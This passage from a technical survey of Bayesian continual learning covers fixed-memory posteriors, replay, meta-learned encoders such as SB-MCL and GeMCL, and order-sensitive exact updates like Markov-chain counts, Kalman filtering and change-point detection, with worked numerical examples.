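Lee and colleagues claim that forgetting is inevitable without an exponential-family posterior or a growing memory. The theorem on fixed-size summaries supports this, within its conditions, if forgetting means losing any information that bears on the posterior. Because the theorem covers only lossless summaries, it does not show that performance on old tasks must get worse. A classifier can lose a great deal of information about its training data and still classify every test point correctly.

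The measured losses vary widely. On Permuted MNIST, networks of the same fixed size ended with accuracies from 82% to 90%, depending only on the approximation used. An exponential-family posterior does not guarantee good performance on old tasks. The learner that ended near 0.8 had one, but its estimate no longer fitted the first group of readings.

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, address accuracy more directly, using a criterion that any setting of the weights either passes or fails on a given task, such as an average error below some limit. An optimal learner must finish each task with weights that pass on every task so far. Since any task might come next, the learner has to remember which settings are still possible. They prove that under certain conditions it must have *perfect memory*, meaning that its stored information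 identifies at least one member of every group of equivalent settings that have passed every task so far.

A learner need not store more as data arrive to keep all the information it needs. Suppose a temperature estimate is acceptable if it is within one degree of every reading. After readings of 2, 2.5 and 3 degrees, the acceptable estimates are those between 2 and 3. The learner can work out this range from the lowest and highest readings alone, however many arrive. Doing the same for a neural network is harder because the set of acceptable weights can have a very complicated shape, and nobody knows a short description of it.

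Taken literally, the definition also requires success on every possible sequence of tasks, which no learner can achieve if two tasks conflict. The result makes more sense for a learner that finds shared weights whenever they exist. Even then, it applies only to guaranteed success, and a learner that usually does well could manage with less.

Knoblauch and colleagues also argue that optimal continual learning is NP-hard, meaning that it has no efficient general algorithm unless P = NP. Their example is a linear model whose predictions must fall within a fixed tolerance, so the acceptable weights form a polytope, a region with flat sides. This example looks easier than they suggest, because a learner that has kept the inequalities defining the region can use linear programming to find a point in it in polynomial time. For neural networks, finding suitable weights can be hard even with all the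 data available, in which case the difficulty is not specific to learning in sequence. Lee and colleagues cite the hardness result as ruling out a universal algorithm for continual learning, but at most it rules out an efficient one that always meets the criterion.

### Replay keeps part of the data

The memory result is more useful in practice because it gives a reason to keep some old examples. A *replay buffer* is a store of past examples that the learner reuses while training on new ones. Lee and colleagues describe it as preserving part of the sufficient statistic. VCL leaves the stored examples out of the Gaussian and applies their likelihood only when it makes predictions, so they pass through one approximation instead of many.

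On Permuted MNIST, storing 200 examples per task raised VCL's accuracy from 90% to 93%, and storing 5,000 per task raised it to 95.5%. The stored examples required extra memory. The Gaussian for that network takes about 179,000 numbers, while 200 images take about 157,000 pixel values for each task, or nearly 1.6 million after ten tasks, although a pixel needs fewer bits than a weight.

*Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction* (Khan, 2025) explains the error that replay reduces. After training, the stored Gaussian represents each past example only by a simple substitute for its loss, such as a quadratic function of the weights. When new data move the weights, the substitutes stop matching the true losses. To recover the Gaussian that batch training would have chosen, the learner must add a correction for this mismatch, summed over every past example. The correction is zero for linear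 regression with a full covariance matrix, so the learner can safely discard its data in that case, but it is generally nonzero for a neural network. Replay partly corrects the mismatch using a few stored examples, which takes less computation than using them all.

### Larger networks

Work from 2025 and 2026 applies the same ideas to much larger models, where even storing the approximation is a problem. *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (2026) uses a factorization called *K-FAC* for large language models. K-FAC replaces a layer's Fisher matrix with two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces the number of entries from about 280 trillion to 34 million. K-FAC keeps some of the dependence between weights that EWC discards, but only within a layer, and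 it assumes that the inputs and gradients are independent.

Other methods compute a posterior for only some of the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a large model and trains a small set of added weights. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) fits a Laplace approximation to these added weights alone, because fitting one to the full model is often infeasible. The original training data are usually unavailable, so the method estimates the curvature from substitute data, which makes even the first posterior in the sequence partly a guess.

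*BISECT* (2026) uses a rule much like the thermometer's weighted average. It keeps a fraction c/(p + c) of the change from training on the new task along each of a set of directions in weight space, where p and c measure how strongly past and current data constrain the weights in that direction. If the past data constrain them three times as strongly as the current data, the rule keeps a quarter of the change.

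Few studies have measured how close such methods come to batch training for large language models. In *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025) fitted an approximate posterior over the LoRA weights of Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about three billion weights. This improved accuracy by 1.3% and reduced calibration error by 5.4% compared with a standard optimizer. But they did not carry the posterior from one task to the next, so the result doesn't show how much a sequence of updates would lose relative to batch training.

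*Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a more direct comparison, on a much smaller scale, between a network with access to all the data and one that updates only its last layer as new data arrive. The second network's earlier layers act as fixed features, chosen from the original data, and its last layer gets a sequential Bayesian update. The approximation became worse as the networks became deeper, because the last layer held a smaller share of the weights.

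Sequential training can also be more accurate than batch training. In *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026), language models first learned a broad rule, then a revision that added a finer distinction. When all the weights could change, this usually gave higher final accuracy than training on the final rule directly. The models used ordinary fine-tuning, with no posterior.

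## Learned encoders with Gaussian posteriors: combining neural networks with exact updates

A neural network has no known exact posterior of fixed size over its weights, but the weights don't have to be updated as data arrives. The network can turn each example into a short list of numbers, which a simple conjugate model can use to update its posterior exactly. In Sequential Bayesian Meta-Continual Learning (SB-MCL), Lee and colleagues train the neural networks in advance and then freeze them, so new data can change only the conjugate model.

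The advance training is *meta-learning*, which trains a learning procedure on many short problems so that it does well on new ones. Each problem, or *episode*, has a stream of training examples and a test set. A stream might contain ten images of one handwritten character, then ten of another, and so on, and the test set would contain new images of the same characters. The characters in the evaluation episodes never appear in meta-training, so memorizing characters in advance doesn't help.

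### One episode, step by step

When an example (xₜ, yₜ) arrives, the encoder outputs two lists of numbers, ẑₜ and Pₜ. The system treats ẑₜ as a noisy measurement of a hidden vector z that describes the whole episode, and Pₜ as the precision of that measurement in each coordinate. The belief about z is a normal distribution with mean μ and precision Λ, which the system updates by

Λₜ = Λₜ₋₁ + Pₜ and μₜ = Λₜ⁻¹(Λₜ₋₁μₜ₋₁ + Pₜẑₜ).

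Both precision matrices are diagonal, so each coordinate behaves like the cold-room thermometer, except that the noise level can differ between readings. Suppose one coordinate starts with mean 0 and precision 1. The first example gives ẑ = 2 with precision 1, which moves the mean to 1 and raises the precision to 2. The second gives ẑ = 4 with precision 3, which moves the mean to (2 × 1 + 3 × 4)/5 = 2.8. In the reverse order, the mean moves to 3 and then to 2.8. An encoder can give a smudged image a low precision so that the image barely moves the mean.

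After the stream ends, a second network makes the predictions. It receives a test input and a value of z drawn from the posterior, and the system averages its predictions over five such draws. In the general version of SB-MCL, z has 512 coordinates, so the memory holds 512 means and 512 precisions however long the stream is. In one benchmark, the input is a rotated image of a character and the output is the angle of rotation. The second network was not trained on these characters, so z must contain information about which way up they go.

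### Meta-training without going through the stream in order

Writing P₀ for Λ₀ and ẑ₀ for μ₀, the equivalent batch formula is

Λ_T = Σ Pₜ and μ_T = Λ_T⁻¹ Σ Pₜẑₜ,

where the sums run from 0 to T. During meta-training the system uses this formula to process a whole episode in parallel. It then measures how well the second network predicts, and gradient descent adjusts both networks through the sums.

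OML, an earlier meta-learning method, can't take this shortcut because it learns the stream by gradient descent. It updates the weights of a small network after each example, so each step has to wait for the one before, and meta-training has to differentiate through all of these updates. For 50,000 steps of meta-training on one graphics processor, OML took 6.5 hours on image classification, while SB-MCL took 40 minutes. With a diffusion model, which generates images, OML took five days and SB-MCL took eight hours.

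Most of the benchmarks come from *Recasting Continual Learning as Sequence Modeling* (2023), which feeds the whole stream to a transformer as one long prompt. A transformer can also process a training stream in parallel, and its meta-training for classification took 1.2 hours. But the computation it needs per example grows with the number of examples it has already seen, while SB-MCL's stays constant.

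### Prototypical Networks, GeMCL and ALPaCA

SB-MCL includes three earlier methods as special cases. In all three, a conjugate model takes the encoder's output and makes the predictions, so there is no separate prediction network.

Prototypical Networks average the encodings of each class and assign a new input to the class with the nearest average. This is equivalent to modeling each class with a normal distribution that has the same variance in every direction and a flat prior on its mean. The learner needs only a sum and a count for each class.

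GeMCL (Generative Meta-Continual Learning) also learns how spread out each class is. Its prior is the Normal-Gamma distribution, which is conjugate when the mean and precision of a normal distribution are both unknown. Beyers, Ziki and van der Merwe (2026), in *Scaling few-shot spoken word classification with generative meta-continual learning*, set out the update for each coordinate of the encoding. After n examples of a class, the estimated mean is the average z̄, and the two parameters that govern the precision are

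α = α₀ + n/2 and β = β₀ + (n/2)(average of z² − z̄²).

If a coordinate takes the values 1, 2 and 3, the mean is 2, α rises by 1.5 and β rises by 1. These updates can be computed from the count, the sum and the sum of squares alone. GeMCL assigns a new input to the class that gives its encoding the highest predictive density. Meta-training sets α₀ and β₀ along with the encoder's weights, so the system starts with a realistic estimate of how much examples of one class vary.

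ALPaCA does the same for regression by running the exact linear regression update on features from a meta-trained encoder. It uses a fixed amount of memory, while the two classifiers use a fixed amount per class and so need more as new classes appear.

### Results on short streams

Lee and colleagues meta-trained and tested the methods on streams of ten tasks with ten examples each, and averaged the results over 512 test episodes and five training runs. Omniglot is a small collection of handwritten characters, CASIA has 3.9 million images of 7,400 Chinese characters, and Celeb has 10 million photographs of 100,000 celebrities. Lower numbers in the table are better. The SB-MCL results come from GeMCL on the three classification benchmarks, ALPaCA on sine waves, and the general 512-coordinate version elsewhere.

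| Benchmark | SB-MCL | Transformer | OML | "Offline" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, error rate | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.300 |
| CASIA, error rate | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.015 | 0.345 |
| Celeb, error rate | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.331 | 0.625 |
| Sine waves, loss | 0.0011 | 0.0009 | 0.0164 | 0.0045 |
| Completing CASIA images, loss | 0.100 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.146 |
| Completing Celeb images, loss | 0.096 | 0.094 | 0.099 | 0.160 |
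| Rotation of CASIA images, loss | 0.039 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.544 |

SB-MCL beats OML on every benchmark. It also beats the transformer on the two sets of handwritten characters, but the transformer matches or slightly beats it on the other five benchmarks. The rotation loss is 1 minus the cosine of the angular error, so losses of 0.039 and 0.034 correspond to typical errors of about 16 and 15 degrees.

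For offline learning, the last column gives the best test score of a new network trained from scratch on the 100 examples of one episode, in random order and for as many steps as necessary. On CASIA this network got 34.5% of the test images wrong (16.5% in the paper's extended results) and GeMCL got 0.2% wrong, even though offline learning normally sets an upper limit on what a sequential learner can achieve. GeMCL did better because its encoder had already learned from thousands of other Chinese characters during meta-training, while the offline network had seen only ten. The proper batch counterpart of GeMCL is GeMCL with the batch formula, which would make exactly the same predictions.

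### Longer streams and a new dataset

The transformer was meta-trained only on streams of 100 examples, and it failed on longer ones. When the number of CASIA characters doubled from 10 to 20, its error rose from 0.4% to 51%, and with 500 characters it reached 98%. With twenty examples of each of the original ten characters, the error was almost as high, at 50.5%, so forgetting old characters is an unlikely explanation.

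With 500 characters, GeMCL's error rose only to 3.6%, compared with 56% for OML. GeMCL's formulas apply to any number of examples, and adding a new character doesn't change the stored statistics of the old ones. Its error rises because there are more characters that each test image could be mistaken for.

ALPaCA had more trouble with sine waves. Its loss rose from 0.001 with ten tasks to 0.228 with 500, which is worse than the 0.198 of a network trained from scratch on the same data. The update was still exact, so batch learning with the same encoder would have given the same loss. Evidently, a linear model on a fixed set of features didn't have the capacity to fit so many tasks at once. This fits Lee and colleagues' description of their framework as turning forgetting into a question of representational capacity.

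They also meta-trained on CASIA and tested on Omniglot. GeMCL's error was 2.3%, compared with 10.2% for a transformer variant with a constant cost per example and 44.5% for OML. The rotation task transferred much less well. SB-MCL had the lowest loss, 0.640, but that is equivalent to an error of nearly 70 degrees, and random guessing would give a loss of 1. SB-MCL's updates are exact, but they can't correct for an encoder that extracts the wrong information.

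### Exact for which likelihood?

In the general version of SB-MCL, the update multiplies the prior by one factor for each example,

exp(−½(ẑₜ − z)ᵀPₜ(ẑₜ − z)),

and does so without error. But this factor is a *pseudo-likelihood*, a formula that the encoder supplies. The second network defines a likelihood of its own, the probability p(yₜ | xₜ, z) that it gives to the output. The posterior that follows from Bayes' rule is proportional to p(z) times the product of those probabilities, and for a neural network it is generally not normal. SB-MCL's posterior is exact for the pseudo-likelihoods and only an approximation to this one. *Exploiting Inferential Structure in Neural Processes* (2023) describes an earlier use of the same update as inference in a "surrogate" model.

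Meta-training brings the two posteriors closer together. Writing q for the normal distribution that SB-MCL stores, the networks learn to maximize

E_q[log p(test outputs | z) + log p(training outputs | z)] − KL(q ‖ p(z)),

where E_q is an average over z drawn from q, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which keeps q from straying too far from the prior without good reason. Apart from a constant, this is a lower bound on the log probability of the test outputs. The bound is tight only if q equals the posterior given the training and test examples together.

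Since the encoder isn't given the test examples, this objective makes q too confident. In the thermometer example, the prior is N(0, 1) and the noise has variance 1. If each episode has one training reading and one test reading, the q that maximizes the objective on average has the correct mean but a variance of 1/3, which is the posterior variance after both readings. The correct posterior variance after the training reading alone is 1/2.

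A product of normal factors has only one peak, but the model can still predict two, as in the likelihood from the Cauchy readings −3 and 3, because z doesn't have to be the unknown quantity itself. For example, an encoder with 512 coordinates could use each coordinate to record whether a reading fell in a particular narrow interval. The mean of z would then approximate a histogram of the readings, and the second network could use it to compute a prediction with two peaks. In that case the variance of z would describe uncertainty about the histogram, and could not be read as uncertainty about the centre.

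Lee and colleagues also tried giving the second network only the posterior mean, and the scores were nearly the same. This suggests that the posterior variance matters little for accuracy, though the experiments don't establish how SB-MCL's encoders use z.

GeMCL and ALPaCA are exact in a stronger sense, because they use the same conjugate model for learning and prediction. Given the frozen encoder and the prior, their posterior follows from applying Bayes' rule to a stated model of the encodings (or, for ALPaCA, of the outputs given the encodings). Because this model describes encodings rather than raw images, no amount of data will separate two characters that the encoder gives the same encoding.

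### What a sum of encodings can represent

Everything SB-MCL retains from a stream is in the sums of Pₜ and Pₜẑₜ. Its predictions therefore depend on the training examples through a function of the form

f(X) = ρ(Σ φ(x)),

where φ encodes each example and ρ turns the total into an answer. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, studied networks of this form. They point out that exponential families with conjugate priors are an instance, because the probability they give to a data set depends on Σ T(x) and the number of examples.

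Such networks can work well on sets larger than those they were trained on. Zaheer and colleagues trained one to add at most ten digits and tested it on as many as 100, where it did much better than recurrent networks, which process the digits in order. The test favoured this network because it has a built-in sum.

They also proved that if the examples come from a countable collection, every function that ignores order can be written in this form, even when the total is a single number. The proof gives each possible example its own digit position, so the total records which examples are present. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets*, point out that this encoding is highly discontinuous, so an ordinary neural network cannot compute it. Packing two numbers into one by alternating their digits has the same problem.

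With continuous φ and ρ, they prove that a total with M entries is enough to represent every continuous, order-invariant function of M real numbers, and that some functions, such as the maximum, need all M entries. If the total determines the maximum, two sets with the same total have the same largest number. Removing that number from both sets subtracts the same encoding from both totals, so the remaining totals still agree and the second-largest numbers must also be equal. Repeating this shows that the sets are identical, so the total determines every number in the set. It therefore needs at least M entries, because no continuous function can map every set of M real numbers to fewer than M numbers without giving two different sets the same output. Koopman's proof about sufficient statistics uses the same topological fact.

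The bus passenger stores the longest wait as one number and updates it by comparing it with each new wait, rather than by adding. So whether a short summary exists depends partly on how the learner may combine examples.

An approximate answer can need far less memory than an exact one. *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues, 2021) gives a one-number approximation to the maximum of M numbers, (1/a) log Σ exp(ax), which is never too low and at most (log M)/a too high. For 100 bus waits and a = 10, the error is at most 0.46 minutes. However, some functions allow no such saving, such as the one that sorts the numbers from largest to smallest and then alternately adds and subtracts them. If the total has fewer than M entries, the worst-case error for this function is at least as large as that of always guessing the midpoint between its extremes.

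Typical data can need a shorter summary than the worst case. In the 2019 paper, Wagstaff and colleagues trained networks to predict the median of a set. The error stopped falling at a summary length that grew roughly in line with the size of the set but stayed below it. They suggest that the networks had learned to estimate the median for the kinds of distribution in their training data, which takes less information than computing it for every possible set.

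The same reasoning applies to SB-MCL. A hundred images of 28 by 28 pixels contain 78,400 numbers, while the general version stores 1,024. For sets of N vectors with D entries each, *Universal Representation of Permutation-Invariant Functions on Vectors and Tensors* (2023) proves that a sum whose size is proportional to ND is enough under certain conditions, but SB-MCL's memory is too small for this result to help. SB-MCL therefore has no guarantee that its memory suffices for every function of the stream. It relies on meta-training to learn which information to keep, and on new episodes needing the same kind of information.

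### The cost compared with an exact posterior

Measuring what such a summary loses requires a problem whose exact posterior is known. Young (2026), in *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes*, uses Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions under which the function's values at any set of inputs are jointly normal. Its posterior has a closed formula, but computing it takes time proportional to the cube of the number of examples. A neural process is a faster, learned substitute that encodes the examples, pools the encodings, often by averaging them, and predicts from the result.

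Young splits the resulting error into three parts. One arises because a summary of limited length loses some detail about where the inputs lie. This loss shrinks quickly as the summary gets longer if the functions are smooth, but more slowly if they are rough. Another part arises because the neural process computes its uncertainty from a summary that includes the outputs, whereas the uncertainty in a Gaussian process with known noise depends only on the inputs, just as the precision matrix in linear regression contains no outputs. Young's upper bound on this part of the error doesn't shrink to zero as data accumulate. A network could still avoid it by learning to compute its uncertainty from parts of the summary that ignore the outputs, and Young recommends building networks that do so by design.

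The remaining part comes from combining a single encoder for all data sets with plain averaging. The exact posterior precision depends on products of pairs of features, which an average of the features doesn't contain. In the one-dimensional case that Young works out, the divergence from the exact posterior is about 1/(8n) when the number of examples n is large, or roughly 0.001 for n = 100. Averaging the products reduces the divergence to the order of 1/n², and it brings back the table Σxxᵀ that exact linear regression stores.

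SB-MCL is outside the class of models that Young analyses, but it shares some of their features. Its precisions Pₜ come from an encoder that receives the outputs, and they are diagonal. Because they are diagonal, the stored distribution can't directly express dependence between coordinates of z. The encoder can compensate by computing products itself, if 512 coordinates are enough to hold them.

### Successors that keep or relax the frozen encoder

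*Continual learning via probabilistic exchangeable sequence modelling* (Xing and Yau, 2025) presents CL-BRUNO, which combines an exact update with a network that continues to learn. The network is a normalizing flow, an invertible function that maps each feature vector to a latent vector z. Within a task, each coordinate of z has variance ν, and its values for any two examples have covariance ρ. This is the thermometer model in different notation, with a hidden mean of variance ρ and independent noise of variance ν − ρ (in the cold-room example, ρ = 1 and ν = 2). CL-BRUNO can therefore update its predictions recursively without storing earlier examples.

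When a new task arrives, however, gradient descent retrains the flow. To limit forgetting, CL-BRUNO uses the previous version of the model to generate artificial examples of the old tasks and mixes them with the new data. It also penalizes changes in the examples that the flow generates from given latent values. Without this penalty, accuracy on five pairs of handwritten digits fell from 94.7% to 73.4%. The exact update doesn't protect against this forgetting, because the stored means describe latent values from the old flow. They remain useful only if the new flow gives the old examples similar values.

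CL-BRUNO did best on biomedical data. On gene-activity measurements from 10,535 tumours, with 33 cancer types arriving in six groups, it misclassified 13.9%, compared with 32.2% for the best of three other methods that store no data. On ten classes of small photographs, its accuracy was 42.1%, compared with 55.1% for the best method that stores no examples and 70.5% for the best one that stores 500.

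Xing and Yau say the trained model should not depend on the order in which batches of a task arrive, since they assume the combined data are exchangeable. For the image benchmarks, though, they trained a feature extractor on only the first batch and then froze it, so the first classes shaped the features used for all the others. They suggest this explains a weak result of 11.7% on a benchmark with 200 classes.

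Beyers and colleagues kept the encoder frozen and increased the number of classes. They meta-trained GeMCL on 8,915 English words, in episodes of 25 words with five recordings each, and then had it learn 1,000 new words from five recordings of each. They compared it with HuBERT, a speech network pre-trained on 960 hours of audio. After every 25 new words, they trained a new classifier on top of HuBERT using all the words so far. This is a fairer batch baseline than the one on CASIA, because HuBERT, like GeMCL, has prior training.

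GeMCL was more accurate than the HuBERT classifier below 450 words and less accurate above 750, and was about two percentage points behind at 1,000. When new words arrived, GeMCL's accuracy on a given word changed by 0.5 points on average, compared with 7 points for the HuBERT classifier. GeMCL took about four minutes in total to learn the words. The repeated retraining took 124 hours, but retraining from scratch each time and checking progress more often than necessary inflated that figure. *Does language matter for spoken word classification?* (2026) applies GeMCL to several languages, again freezing the encoder and the prior after meta-training.

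### Where the order of the data disappears

Lee and colleagues call the loss of data order a fundamental limitation of SB-MCL. The loss does no harm on their benchmarks, where task order doesn't matter, but they warn that the method may work poorly on a curriculum, where later lessons depend on earlier ones. They attribute the limitation to the exponential-family posterior and propose relaxing the fixed-memory requirement to allow more flexible posteriors.

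SB-MCL loses the order of the data because its encoder processes each example separately. Lee and colleagues' diagram of how the data arise includes a time variable that influences the inputs, but the encoder doesn't receive that variable. More memory alone would not be enough to fix this, since the Dirichlet process also ignores order, even though its memory keeps growing.

If the encoder also received each example's position in the stream, or the previous example, ẑₜ and Pₜ could reflect the order. The update would still be a sum and exact for the pseudo-likelihoods, the memory would still be 1,024 numbers, and meta-training could still process the whole stream in parallel. But the designer would have to decide how much of the past to include, as with the coin learner's separate counts.

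## Markov chains, drifting quantities and change points: exact updating that uses order

Lee and colleagues attribute SB-MCL's insensitivity to data order to its exponential-family posterior. In their survey *When Meta-Learning Meets Online and Continual Learning*, Son, Lee and Kim (2023) make the same claim about exponential-family posteriors in general, on the grounds that sufficient statistics "are defined to be invariant to the order of the data".

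The definition of a sufficient statistic does not require invariance to order. The invariance comes from assuming that the examples are conditionally i.i.d. If order matters under the model, a sufficient statistic has to keep the relevant information about order. The survey is right about the methods it discusses, since Prototypical Networks, GeMCL, ALPaCA and SB-MCL all encode each example separately and pool the results. But it attributes their invariance to the wrong cause, and a designer who believed it might give up exact updating unnecessarily.

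### Transition counts

In a Markov chain, the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. The coin learner that kept separate counts after 0 and after 1, and so predicted 0101… cheaply, was using this model. Write pᵢⱼ for the unknown probability that symbol j follows symbol i, and nᵢⱼ for the number of times it has done so. Given the first symbol, the likelihood is the product of pᵢⱼ raised to the power nᵢⱼ, which equals

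exp(Σ nᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ).

The data enter only through the table of transition counts, so this table and the first symbol are together sufficient.

The sequences 0101 and 0011 both contain two 0s and two 1s, so a learner with one pair of counts can't tell them apart. Their transition tables differ:

| Sequence | 0 then 0 | 0 then 1 | 1 then 0 | 1 then 1 | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
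| 0101 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 0011 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

The last column comes from giving each row of transition probabilities its own Dirichlet prior and updating it as for a die. A transition from i to j adds 1 to the jth parameter in row i and leaves the other rows unchanged. Both sequences end in 1, so the next prediction uses only the second row. With flat priors, the predicted probability is (1 + 1)/(2 + 1) for one sequence and (1 + 0)/(2 + 1) for the other.

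This posterior is a product of Dirichlet distributions, which is an exponential family. For an alphabet of d symbols, storing it takes d² counts, however long the sequence is. The learner is therefore exact, uses a fixed amount of memory and is sensitive to the order of the data.

In the survey's defence, the update is still a sum. The learner can count the pairs of neighbouring symbols in any order and get the same table, so the invariance now applies to transitions rather than symbols. Some reorderings of the symbols also leave the table unchanged. Of the 20 arrangements of three 0s and three 1s, the learner treats 001101, 001011, 011001 and 010011 alike, because all four start with 0 and contain the same transitions.

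Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains*, call this weaker symmetry *partial exchangeability*, meaning that any two sequences with the same first symbol and the same transition counts are equally probable. They prove that a recurrent process, one that keeps returning to its starting state, is partially exchangeable exactly when it is a mixture of Markov chains. So someone who judges that only the start and the transitions matter is reasoning as if there were an unknown table of transition probabilities and a prior over it. *A reversible infinite HMM using normalised random measures* (2014) describes the first state and the transition counts as the sufficient statistics under this symmetry. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) states that predictions depend on the past only through those quantities.

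De Finetti had suggested a version of the theorem without recurrence, but it was wrong. Halberstam and Hutchcroft (2024), in *Proof of the Diaconis–Freedman Conjecture on partially-exchangeable processes*, give the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, … as a counterexample. No other sequence has the same start and the same transitions, so a process that always produces this one is partially exchangeable. But no Markov chain can reliably repeat each number exactly once, because its chance of another 0 is the same after the second 0 as after the first. For processes like this, which visit each state only finitely often, Halberstam and Hutchcroft proved that there is at most one partially exchangeable process for any given start and complete set of transition counts.

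### A temperature that drifts

The Markov learner assumes that the transition probabilities never change. In the Kalman filter, the unknown quantity itself moves. Suppose the cold room warms and cools at random between readings, so that

zₜ = zₜ₋₁ + wₜ and xₜ = zₜ + eₜ,

where wₜ is normal with mean 0 and variance q, and eₜ is normal with mean 0 and variance r. The filter alternates two steps.

The *predict* step works out what the last posterior implies about the temperature now, by averaging over all the values the temperature could have had before:

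p(zₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = ∫ p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁) p(zₜ₋₁ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) dzₜ₋₁.

If the last posterior was N(m, v), then zₜ is the sum of two independent normal quantities, so its distribution is N(m, v + q), with the same best guess but more uncertainty.

The *correct* step applies Bayes' rule to the new reading, with N(m, v + q) as the prior. This is the ordinary thermometer update. The mean becomes m + K(xₜ − m) and the variance becomes (1 − K)(v + q), where

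K = (v + q)/(v + q + r).

Let the prior for the temperature at the first reading be N(0, 1), and let q and r both be 1. A first reading of 0 leaves the mean at 0 and cuts the variance to 1/2. Drift raises the variance to 3/2, so K is 3/5, and a second reading of 4 moves the mean to 2.4. If the 4 comes first, the mean moves to 2, and the 0 then lowers it to 0.8. A learner whose model has no drift ends with a mean of 1.33 in either order.

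With drift, the mean after two readings is 0.2x₁ + 0.6x₂. That weighted sum is a sufficient statistic for the current temperature, and swapping the readings changes it. The posterior is still normal and the learner still stores two numbers. (A posterior over the whole history of temperatures would need more storage with each reading.)

As more readings arrive, K settles at about 0.618, whereas without drift it keeps shrinking. The least-mean-squares algorithm uses a fixed rate, so it gave later readings too much weight when the temperature was constant. If the temperature drifts in this way, a fixed rate of 0.618 is almost exactly right.

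All this depends on knowing q. If the engineer sets q to 100, the estimate almost equals the last reading: it is 3.96 when 4 follows 0, and 0.02 when 0 follows 4. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) states that the Kalman filter's good performance depends on choosing this quantity well.

### Sudden changes

Some quantities stay constant for a long time and then jump. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) models the data as segments separated by unknown *change points*. Within each segment, the examples are i.i.d. given that segment's parameters, which are drawn independently from the same prior. If the time of the last change were known, the learner could use an ordinary conjugate update on the examples since then. Because it is unknown, the learner keeps a probability and a separate conjugate summary for every possible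 *run length*, the number of examples since the last change.

When an example arrives, the learner uses each summary to compute the example's probability, and multiplies the probability of that summary's run length by the result. A fraction H of each product, where H is the assumed chance of a change at that point, goes to a new run of length zero, and the rest goes to a run one example longer. After rescaling the probabilities to sum to one, the learner adds the example's T(x) to every existing summary and starts a new summary from the prior. To predict the next example, it averages the predictions from all the summaries, weighted by the run-length probabilities.

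Every step follows from Bayes' rule, so the answer is exact, but the list of run lengths grows by one entry with each example. Adams and MacKay note that memory and computation per step both grow in proportion to the number of examples seen so far. The learner has discarded nothing, because subtracting the summary for one run length from the summary for the next gives T(x) for a single past example, and the full list therefore gives T(x) for every past example.

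Their remedy is to drop the least likely run lengths when these have a total probability below a threshold such as one in ten thousand. The average amount of computation then depends on how long runs typically last, but the worst case is no better, and the result is only approximate. They ran the method on 4,050 magnetic measurements from the drilling of a well, where drops in the estimated run length lined up with jumps in the average reading. They also applied it to daily stock returns from 1972 to 1975 and to a century of British coal-mining disasters. In each case they judged the results by eye and did not score the method against others.

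Memory grows because the learner doesn't know the parameters of each new segment. Suppose instead that an AI advisor is either working, and right 99% of the time, or broken, and right 1% of the time, and that it switches between the two with probability 1/1,000 before each answer. Because these rates are known, the learner needs to store only the probability that the advisor is broken. After a long run of right answers, one wrong answer raises this probability to 9%, and a second raises it to 91%. The updates are exact and depend on the order of the answers. One number is enough because the advisor has only two possible states, just as a short list of hypotheses allowed a fixed memory for Cauchy readings.

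The segments also have to be as simple as the model assumes. *Bayesian Autoregressive Online Change-Point Detection with Time-Varying Parameters* (2024) relaxes the i.i.d. assumption within segments, so that a reading can depend on earlier ones. In *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2023) warn that the standard method reports changes that never happened whenever its model describes the data badly. It reported three such changes during the "Twitter flash crash" of April 2013, a brief plunge in the Dow Jones index, while their version reported none. Their version limits the influence of extreme readings and still has a conjugate update, but it produces a generalized posterior rather than the one Bayes' rule gives for the original likelihood.

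### Discounting old evidence

Discounting the stored statistics by a constant factor, as ParetoBandit does, follows a changing quantity with less computation. Memory use stays fixed, but the result is no longer the posterior for i.i.d. data.

It can be close to the posterior for a different model, though. With r = 1, the Kalman filter's predict step multiplies the thermometer's stored χ and ν by 1/(1 + qν). In the two-reading example this factor is 1/3, so a learner that discounts by 1/3 between the readings also gets 2.4 and 0.8. The Kalman factor then changes as evidence builds up, and settles at 0.382. A learner that always discounts by 0.382 therefore ends up with the right posterior for this kind of drift. When readings stop, the drift model adds q to the variance at every step, while constant discounting makes the variance grow exponentially by multiplying it by a fixed number.

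The earlier case of a source that gives 1,000 right answers and then fails completely shows most clearly how discounting differs from change-point detection. The table gives each learner's estimated chance that the next answer will be right. All three learners start from a flat prior. The second discounts its counts by a factor of 0.99, and the third assumes a change with probability 1/1,000 before each answer.

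| Wrong answers so far | One pair of counts | Discounted counts | Change-point learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 99.8% | 98.0% | 75% |
| 2 | 99.7% | 97.1% | 34% |
| 10 | 98.9% | 89.6% | 9% |
| 100 | 90.8% | 36.9% | 1% |

The change-point learner reacts fastest by far, but it stores about a thousand pairs of counts, while each of the others stores one. It is also sensitive to single slips. One slip raises its estimated probability of a change to about a half, and a right answer immediately afterwards lowers that only to about a third. The discounting learner reacts slowly here and is permanently at a disadvantage when nothing changes, because it never holds more than about 100 answers' worth of evidence.

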